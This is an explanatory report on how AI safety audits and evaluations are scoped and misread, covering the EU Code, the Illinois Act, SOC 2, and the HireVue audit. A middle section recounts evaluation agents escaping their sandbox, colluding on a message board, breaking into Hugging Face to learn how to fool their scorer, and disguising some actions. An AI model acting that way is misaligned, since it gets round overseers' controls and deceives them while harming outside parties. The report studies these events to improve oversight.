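No instrument fully covers misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developer or user intends. The EU Code comes closest because it always requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control. But a model that quietly cheats at its work is misaligned even if people can still shut it down. Evaluators also tend to study one agent at a time for hours, while a developer may run thousands of them together for days. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one part in isolation and treating the result as if it applied to the whole.

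### External evaluation under the EU Code

The Commission released the Code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations worldwide. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

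Before placing such a model on the market, a signatory must run its own tests and also have the model tested by qualified outside evaluators. These evaluators must not depend on the signatory for money, operations or management. The signatory must give them enough time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks.

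Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. This makes the Code stronger on dangerous capabilities than any of the audits and certificates in the table.

The duty has two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it already knows well. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different danger. The older model can qualify for comparison because it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter, so outsiders may never have tested either model. This exception matters less for a developer's most capable new model, which will usually score higher than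 the older ones on those benchmarks.

A signatory may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter more, because evaluators are scarce, especially the specialists needed for the most dangerous models.

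Timing leaves a larger gap. The duty to use outside evaluators is part of the full risk assessment, which signatories must complete before a model goes on the market and repeat after certain material changes. During development, they can run lighter tests, such as automated ones, without outsiders. A company that builds a model only for its own researchers may therefore never have to show it to outside evaluators.

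The Code does deal with internal use elsewhere. Its security rules apply throughout a model's life and call for sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to stop a model from escaping. They also call for regular outside security reviews, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which few frontier developers are likely to say of their own expertise.

For published weights, the Code requires safeguards that can withstand retraining meant to remove them, and the company must consider its release plans. Evaluators can test the safeguards by retraining a copy as an outsider might. The duty to secure the weights ends once they are public, which makes sense because there is nothing left to steal. But the company can't recall the copies if someone later finds a better way to remove the safeguards. Company D's smaller model might avoid the whole process. If it took 5 × 10^24 operations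 to train, it would fall below the EU's presumption threshold and far below the Illinois threshold.

The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four on its list. It suggests considering, for example, public mental health, discrimination, privacy and the concentration of power. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Weaker chatbots can also give biased answers or encourage someone to self-harm, so a company could argue that these harms don't qualify. Brundage and colleagues would include them, because one of their four categories for frontier audits is "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI.

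The Code's clearest advantage on unknown hazards is that it requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behavior instead of working through a fixed set of questions. Evaluators may still find nothing, but a fixed list of tests could catch a new hazard only if it resembled a known one.

### What Illinois counts as a catastrophe

The Illinois General Assembly built its audit around catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term decides much of what the auditor looks at. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

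- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude far more than the exact death threshold does. The exact number matters little because nobody can forecast whether an attack would kill 45 people or 55. But suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and contributes to one suicide a year for every million of them. That would be 100 deaths a year, about twice the threshold, but no single incident would come near it.

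The list of acts also seems to leave out cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help, which are an obvious danger. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write attack code and shuts down the computers of several hospitals, and 60 patients die. This wasn't an attack without human oversight, because the gang supervised the model throughout. It also didn't involve any of the four kinds of weapon, and the model did exactly what its users wanted. The risk of such an attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition despite the death toll. A lawyer could reply that a gang that launches an agent and walks away isn't meaningfully supervising it. This would bring in the most autonomous attacks, but not ordinary hacking with a model's help. The EU Code doesn't have this gap, because it covers models that make large-scale cyberattacks easier for malicious people.

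The Act excludes three more sources of risk. One is information that anyone can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is sensible for a page from a textbook, but it is harder to apply to a model that collects steps from 40 scientific papers, corrects the mistakes and puts them in order. A developer could say that all of it was public, but an auditor should be slow to accept that argument, because a working recipe is not very similar to 40 scattered papers.

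Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation would not count however many people it killed. The last covers harm that a model causes together with other software without contributing materially. It changes little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's bill also excludes a loss in the value of shares from property damage, so a panic that cut a company's market value by $10 billion would not count.

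The Act counts unauthorized access to the weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Someone could therefore copy the weights of Company D's large model and keep them for a year without causing a critical safety incident. The auditor should still examine the company's defenses against theft, but a response plan that follows the Act's wording might not apply until someone gets hurt.

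The high threshold is defensible because courts and consumer agencies can deal with many smaller harms after they happen, and the Act leaves duties under other laws in place. An auditor who had to look for every possible harm might also examine none of them properly. Company D could still ask its auditor to use a lower threshold, or to count deaths over a year instead of in one incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

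In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, and each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

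Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

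OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in a service that supplied them with software packages, and around May 26 an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led responders to the same service, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. Within days, agents escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw.

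Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

A SOC 2 report on OpenAI's commercial products would not have covered the evaluation environment. It could have been clean and accurate, since OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. If the scope had included research systems, a practitioner would have had a fair chance of noticing that many workloads shared the same credentials, which is a standard check. But the attack happened even though OpenAI had already removed the shared credentials from new workloads.

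A finding about the ignored warnings would have been more valuable. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance when they dealt with the July 5 compromise. A practitioner who traced the June alert from the first message to the final decision might have discovered that information wasn't reaching the right people. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have found the same problem by reviewing how the company corrects faults, provided the certificate covered research.

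AIUC-1 testers would have examined a finished agent with its normal safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the review system in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A good AIUC-1 result could therefore have been correct about the product without applying to the evaluation environment.

The EU Code would not have required outside evaluators for the research model, because OpenAI had no plans to put it on the market. An outside evaluator could have tested it voluntarily, but probably not under the conditions in which the agents worked, which included long running times, impossible tasks and a service through which they could find one another. OpenAI found that the longer the agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to join the message board. An evaluator who gave one agent a solvable task for an hour might have seen nothing unusual.

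The Illinois audit would have been the most likely to cover the test environment if it had been in force. The Act's list includes evading the developer's control, and frameworks must address models that get around oversight during internal use. OpenAI could have argued that nobody could foresee a test causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but that argument would be weak because the test deliberately measures how well a model can attack computer systems with some of its safeguards off.

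It is less clear whether the auditor would have found the weakness. If the framework said little about sandboxes, the company could have followed it perfectly and still had the weakness. The auditor could have criticized the handling of the alerts in its separate assessment of internal controls, but only if someone had thought to examine it. An auditor reporting on the first half of 2026 would also normally have signed in August or later, so a warning would have helped only if the auditor had taken it to management in June instead of saving it for the report.

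None of these instruments would likely have revealed the unknown flaw itself. Specialists who attack the system on purpose look for such flaws, but even they might have missed this one.

People had described this kind of danger in general terms before the episode, but the controls in OpenAI's evaluation environment were not strong enough to stop it. In 2025, the EU Code named "colluding" with other AI models as a possible source of systemic risk. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers observe that some risks that were hypothetical when California passed its law in 2025, including unauthorized access to outside databases, have since become documented concerns.

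OpenAI set the period of METR's investigation as June 26 to July 13, and METR concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The public therefore has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what happened in May, which METR didn't check.

Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. The investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes otherwise.

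METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Even so, auditors will probably meet this problem again, and an auditor who takes records straight from the company's systems now has to ask whether the models under examination could have altered them.

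Company D runs its own hacking tests on its research cluster, so the broad scope its board committee preferred would include them. Its practitioner could list every service the test environments share, trace each security alert to the person who decided whether the test should continue, and ask the testing team to show that each task has a solution. These checks don't require new science or a prediction of how an agent might escape. Company D should still pay specialists to try to break out of the sandbox, preferably before it puts a more capable model inside.

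## How readers misread assurance reports

Company D's practitioner signs the report on November 20, 2027, with an exception for the model that researchers used nine days early. Most people who rely on the report will see a line on Company D's website, perhaps "independently audited for safety", but never the exception. Some will conclude that an outsider found the models safe.

### What readers are shown

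The restricted SOC 2 report contains the full table of tests and results. The general-use SOC 3 report omits the table but keeps the practitioner's opinion, management's assertion and a short description of the system. If Company D shortened its report in the same way, the public would still learn about the nine days, because the practitioner put that failure in the opinion. It wouldn't learn about failures the practitioner considered tolerable, such as a few former employees who kept their access for an extra week.

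An ISO certificate has a scope sentence and an expiry date, but readers have to ask the company for the list of controls. A website badge typically shows only a logo and the name of a standard, so a visitor can't tell from it the scope, the dates, or whether the company has a Type 1 or a Type 2 report.

Companies have good reasons to publish short versions of assurance reports. A table of failed controls would help an attacker, and few customers want to read a hundred pages. But the readers who know the least about auditing usually get the version with the fewest warnings.

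The Illinois General Assembly's bill will require a large frontier developer to publish a high-level summary of the audit findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must also describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

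The summary is the weak point, because the bill doesn't require the auditor to write or approve it. Company D could lead with the 29 models it tested on time and mention the thirtieth only in the full report. State officials may not be much better informed than the public, since the bill applies the same redactions to their access to the report. But it also exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

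Readers can easily overlook that the yearly audit covers the redaction rule, which is in Section 10. Next year's auditor should therefore check whether this year's redactions were justified, although most readers will no longer be paying attention by then.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Evaluators who work under a private contract have to negotiate what they can publish. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. The next month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

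The companies worried most that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. For example, the amount of computing power behind a new model is valuable to a competitor, but it is also evidence of how fast the company is moving.

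Both companies disputed parts of this account. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. Anthropic said it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms as they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. The anonymous sources said that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

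A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the relevant information itself because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) told French readers that the company would have no veto over the conclusions.

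That was accurate, but a reader could easily expect too much from it. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The contract let METR say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

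The public and private versions of a document can both be true and still leave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than double. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone reading only the public version might reasonably have assumed 1.5.

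METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A news story or sales page that reported only one of these findings would mislead its readers.

Redactions don't always hide something important. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, it counted five redactions, four for intellectual property and one for public safety. It judged that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers therefore can't learn much from the number of redactions. They need someone who has read the hidden text to tell them how important it is.

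### The audit expectation gap

Accountants call the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do the audit expectation gap. The best-known measurement comes from Brenda Porter, who surveyed auditors, company managers, financial professionals and members of the public in New Zealand in 1989 and published the results in 1993. Porter divided the gap into three parts, which *Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance* describes:

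- **Unreasonable expectations** are duties that society wants auditors to perform but that they can't reasonably perform, such as guaranteeing that a company's accounts contain no errors at all.
- **Deficient standards** are duties that auditors could reasonably perform but that no law or professional standard requires.
- **Deficient performance** is the shortfall between the duties auditors already have and how well people think they carry them out.

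In Porter's survey, deficient standards made up 50 percent of the gap, unreasonable expectations 34 percent and deficient performance 16 percent. About two-thirds of the gap therefore had causes other than unreasonable expectations, although the auditing profession has tended to blame public misperception, as Quick notes in a review of the research. The shares depend on which duties count as reasonable, and they come from one country's company audits more than 35 years ago.

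The same division is useful for AI. A customer who believes that Company D's SOC 2 report covers the filter for pathogen questions is mistaken, and a clearer report could correct that belief. But it is reasonable to want an outsider to examine the filter, and meeting that wish requires different criteria rather than a clearer report. Accountants have no criteria of their own yet for frontier model safety, so deficient standards may well make up an even larger share of the gap in AI than they did in New Zealand.

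ACCA, an international body for accountants, divides the gap differently, into what the public doesn't know about audits, what auditors fail to do under existing rules, and how audits would have to change to meet demand. It argues that public ignorance matters partly because it can lead people to push for reform of things that already work. ACCA also says the gap doesn't seem to have narrowed since the term was coined, in part because people expect more as auditors become able to do more. The same could happen in AI safety, where each new testing method is likely to lead readers to expect more from the next report.

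Research on auditing education suggests that a little explanation doesn't help much. Kumari, Ajward and Dissabandara compared the views of professional auditors and undergraduates in Sri Lanka and found an expectation gap. Students who had taken an advanced auditing course had a smaller gap than those who had taken only a basic one, especially in their unreasonable expectations. The basic course made no such difference. The students who took the advanced course may have differed from the others to begin with, so the course may not explain all of the difference. If an introductory auditing course doesn't narrow the gap, a paragraph of small print on a website probably won't either.

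Readers pay some attention to the level of assurance, but also to who provides it. In a 2009 experiment, Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart gave business students sustainability reports with different assurance statements. The students had more confidence in a report when the statement gave reasonable assurance and came from a leading accounting firm. The firm's reputation matters somewhat, since a leading firm has more to lose from a careless opinion. But a famous name, such as that of the firm that signed Facebook's privacy assessments, doesn't widen the scope of the assurance.

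Houston and Taylor's 1999 study looked at WebTrust, a seal that American and Canadian accountants offered to websites in the early days of online shopping. To award it, they examined whether a shop disclosed its business practices, processed orders properly and protected customers' information. Houston and Taylor found an expectation gap here too, as consumers read more into the seal than the accountants had examined. The accountants hadn't examined the goods, for instance, just as a SOC 2 practitioner doesn't examine what an AI model can do.

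Neither study involved AI or professional buyers, so they are only a rough guide to how Company D's customers would react.

### SAS 70

Professional buyers misread SAS 70 reports on a large scale. The AICPA issued SAS 70, short for Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, in 1992 to help auditors of company accounts. If a manufacturer hired a payroll company, the manufacturer's auditor needed to know whether the payroll figures were reliable, and so did the auditors of the payroll company's other customers. Under SAS 70, one auditor could examine the payroll company's controls and write a report for all of these auditors.

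The report was meant for the service company, its customers and their auditors. The service company's management chose the control objectives, and the standard had no fixed list of security requirements.

Demand for SAS 70 reports grew after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made American public companies report on their controls over financial reporting. Corporate buyers also began to ask data centers and software hosts for the reports, often because they wanted to know about security and no other report was better known. Vendors readily supplied them, and many advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although the standard did not provide for a certificate. A data center could choose objectives about locked doors and backup power, leave out encryption, and get a clean opinion.

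In 2010 the research firm Gartner warned that a SAS 70 report was not proof of security, continuity or privacy compliance. New attestation rules replaced SAS 70 for periods ending on or after June 15, 2011. The AICPA created separate reports, SOC 1 for controls relevant to customers' financial reporting and SOC 2 for security.

The change fixed much of the problem, because buyers who cared about security could now get a report with security criteria. Telling them that SAS 70 was the wrong document would have achieved less without a suitable alternative. But companies still call themselves "SOC 2 certified" when they have a practitioner's opinion, possibly with reservations.

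Customers could misread SOC 2 reports as evidence of AI safety, as they once misread SAS 70 reports as evidence of security. SOC 2 reports are respected and easy to get, and a customer worried about dangerous models can ask for one and feel reassured by it.

### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and score job candidates. In 2019, AI researchers called its use of facial analysis "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). The company later told HR Brew that it had sought independent evaluations partly to build trust.

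HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a small consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms. ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020. Its *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, dated December 15, 2020, covers one use of the software: ready-made assessments for hiring people early in their careers. The auditors interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer, groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and a researcher on AI fairness. They then worked with HireVue on a list of concerns and fixes.

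On January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that the audit had concluded that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." The differences between the announcement and the report are small in wording but large in meaning:

| HireVue's public claim | ORCAA's report |
|---|---|
| "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" | "The assessments work as advertised", in a report on ready-made assessments that excludes the custom ones HireVue builds for particular clients |
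| The audited assessment was "a representative use case" | The use case "is not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall" |
| In a subheading, ORCAA "Reviews HireVue’s AI Algorithms" | "This was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue’s use of algorithms" |

The square brackets were the main cause of the misreading. Writers properly use them to clarify a quotation, but here they replaced "the", which referred to one kind of assessment, with the company's name. HireVue did disclose in the next sentence of its release (HireVue, 2021) that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates. But by calling that assessment representative, the company invited readers to generalize from it, which ORCAA had warned against.

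The headline claim left out other limits of the report. ORCAA took HireVue's word on whether it had made the promised fixes. It also accepted HireVue's assurances about data security, which was outside ORCAA's expertise. Those assurances rested partly on a SOC 2 report. ORCAA didn't examine the algorithms' code or training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), although HireVue said it hadn't limited the auditors' access.

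In the same release, HireVue announced that it was dropping facial analysis from new assessments. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* points out that HireVue had decided to start phasing it out before the audit. A reader of the release could easily think that the audit had led to this decision, or had cleared the practice that made HireVue notorious. VentureBeat also notes that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report.

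Several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterizing the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company sells tools for monitoring AI, told The Markup that HireVue was undermining the whole field by turning ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral". HireVue replied that it had been transparent because it had made the report available and specified the audit's scope in its press release. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, said that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. HireVue and ORCAA had chosen one with "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates take.

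This defense is partly convincing. An assessment can share many questions with others and still be an uncommon use of the software, so the word "representative" may have been careless rather than dishonest. The audit also did some good by prompting HireVue to analyze the roughly 5 percent of videos that its software set aside for human review. The company found that the share set aside differed between ethnic groups, largely because of very short answers, and changed how it scored those answers.

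ORCAA also made the misreading easier. Marketers would want to quote the phrase "work as advertised", but its meaning depends on what the company advertises. Elsewhere in the report, ORCAA writes that HireVue ensures "every assessment" meets the main legal standard for fair hiring, a much broader claim than the report's scope supports.

### Five misreadings and the lines that correct them

The first misreading is to assume that a report on one part of a company's work covers all of it. With its brackets, HireVue extended a finding about one kind of assessment to its entire product line. Someone who hears that OpenAI has a SOC 2 report and assumes it covers the models in training makes the same mistake. Desai, whose firm performs such assessments, warns that customers might take limited findings as a broader endorsement when the major risks fall outside the scope. The scope statement and the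 carve-out paragraph should make these limits clear. Company D's report might read: "We examined Company D's testing of its models before internal use. We did not examine its suppliers' controls or any later use of the models."

Readers also **assume that a report on a past period describes the present**, and badges encourage this because they stay on a website until somebody removes them. TRUSTe, a company whose privacy seal appeared on thousands of websites, promised to recheck every site each year. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. In a SOC 2 report, the practitioner gives the dates in the opinion and also warns that controls can become inadequate when conditions change. Company D's practitioner should be more direct: "Our conclusions apply only through September 30, 2027.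 Company D has started using a new model since then."

**Readers easily mistake design for operation** because "Type 1" sounds like a grade, perhaps the better one. Someone who reads that a company's controls are "suitably designed" may assume they work, but the opinion in every Type 1 report states that the auditor did not test whether they did.

Readers can easily mistake **an absence of findings for an absence of problems**, especially when an expert reports it. ORCAA wrote that it "did not find any operational risks" for clients using the assessments. It relied on interviews, meetings and documents, so how much comfort clients should take depends on whether those sources would have revealed such risks. A limited-assurance conclusion has the same weakness, so readers should first read the description of the work. In Company D's cheaper report, that description includes the sentence "We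 did not examine the research cluster's logs or repeat any tests."

The most dangerous mistake for AI is to read **compliance as safety**, as in the news story that described the Illinois law as forcing companies to prove their models safe. Here the relevant line is the one that names the criteria. A practitioner could make it very hard to miss:

> We compared Company D's actions with its own safety framework. We give no opinion on whether the framework is strict enough or whether any of the models is safe.

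A visitor who sees "independently audited for safety" on Company D's website in the spring of 2028 could make four of these mistakes at once, by assuming that the audit covered every use of the models, that it covers the version now running, that the practitioner would have found any danger, and that following the rules made the models safe.

### Labels, plain language, exceptions and liability

A standard label on the front of every report would be cheap, and the practitioner could fill it in within an hour. METR already does part of this. At the top of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), readers find the exact dates of the assessment and a statement on whether the participating companies had redacted anything important to the conclusions. Company D's label might look like this:

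| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question examined | Did staff finish the required tests before they first used each model? |
| Criteria | Company D's own safety framework |
| Period | January 1 to September 30, 2027 |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable |
| Work done | Compared logs and test records for all 30 models; repeated the tests on six |
| Result | Yes, except for one model used nine days early |
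| Not examined | Whether the tests are good enough, whether the models are safe, suppliers' controls |
| Redactions | The pathogen questions and the names of unreleased models |

The "Not examined" row would probably help most, because readers rarely notice what a report omits. It also needs the most judgment. Nobody could list everything that wasn't examined, so the practitioner should list what a reasonable reader might wrongly assume was included. The result row could also confuse readers if audit firms use the same words differently, as they did with "negative" opinions under the EU's Digital Services Act. Someone would have to define the terms, and the AICPA is the obvious candidate in the United States.

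Stating an audit's limits in plain language helps less than one might expect. ORCAA did this near the start of its report, and it made little difference to the headline. The limit has to be in the sentence people will quote. If ORCAA had written "HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career hiring work as advertised", HireVue could still have shortened the quotation, but it would have had to cut words instead of adding its own in brackets. An audit firm can also require in the engagement letter that the client quote the conclusion only in full and link to the report.

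**Publishing the exceptions** would show readers what the practitioner found as well as the verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, goes further and argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She argues that other developers could then copy good safety practices, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good. She accepts that companies will need some redactions.

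A reviewer's reasoning matters as much as its verdict. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. METR would likely have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. If METR had published only its verdict, readers would have thought it endorsed Anthropic's argument.

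One good objection to publishing exceptions is that a list of broken controls is useful to attackers, though a company could delay publication until it had repaired the controls. Another, which is harder to answer, is that careful auditors find more exceptions, so companies that hire them will look worse than companies that don't. Publication would therefore work best alongside the label, where readers can see how much work the practitioner did.

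Liability for misleading claims would give companies a reason to avoid them. The FTC can already act against deceptive advertising, as it did with TRUSTe, and the Illinois ban on misleading statements will add to that. But the worst claims are often literally true. HireVue, for example, quoted a real report. "Independently audited" would also be true of Company D, and its lawyers could argue that it made the statement in good faith and published the report on the same page.

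Liability can also discourage audits. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would uncover a problem their company couldn't fix, leaving it without "plausible deniability". A law that punished only false or misleading descriptions of an audit would discourage audits less than one that punished bad results. The label would make such a law easier to enforce, because a court could compare the advertisement with eight short lines instead of a hundred pages.

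### Do professional buyers already read these reports correctly?

Many people in the industry would say that all this is unnecessary. Accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who understand the service, and a large bank has staff who read the exceptions, check the carve-outs and send the vendor questions. The public doesn't buy cloud computing, so its opinion of a badge hardly matters. The HireVue episode gives this view some support. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, written for human-resources managers, reported that the audit was not comprehensive, so at least some buyers got the warning.

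But SHRM also repeated that the audited assessment was representative, which ORCAA's report contradicts. The buyers who accepted SAS 70 reports as proof of security were also professionals, as were the lawyers whose summaries of the Illinois Act left out the limit on its audit. Skilled readers can also be in a hurry, and a purchasing department that needs a SOC 2 report only to complete a file has little reason to read past the opinion. Because each buyer sees one report at a time, buyers would not notice if hundreds were nearly identical, as the Delve whistleblower alleged.

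The bank's specialists probably read a SOC 2 report correctly for their purpose, finding out whether the vendor will protect the bank's data. They have much less practice with reports on dangerous capabilities, and no special reason to ask about them, because a pandemic or an attack on a power grid would mostly harm people who aren't the vendor's customers. Those people can't sign a confidentiality agreement and request the long report. Legislators and journalists, who might act on their behalf, will also usually have only the public version, so Company D's practitioner should write that version too instead of leaving it to the sales team.
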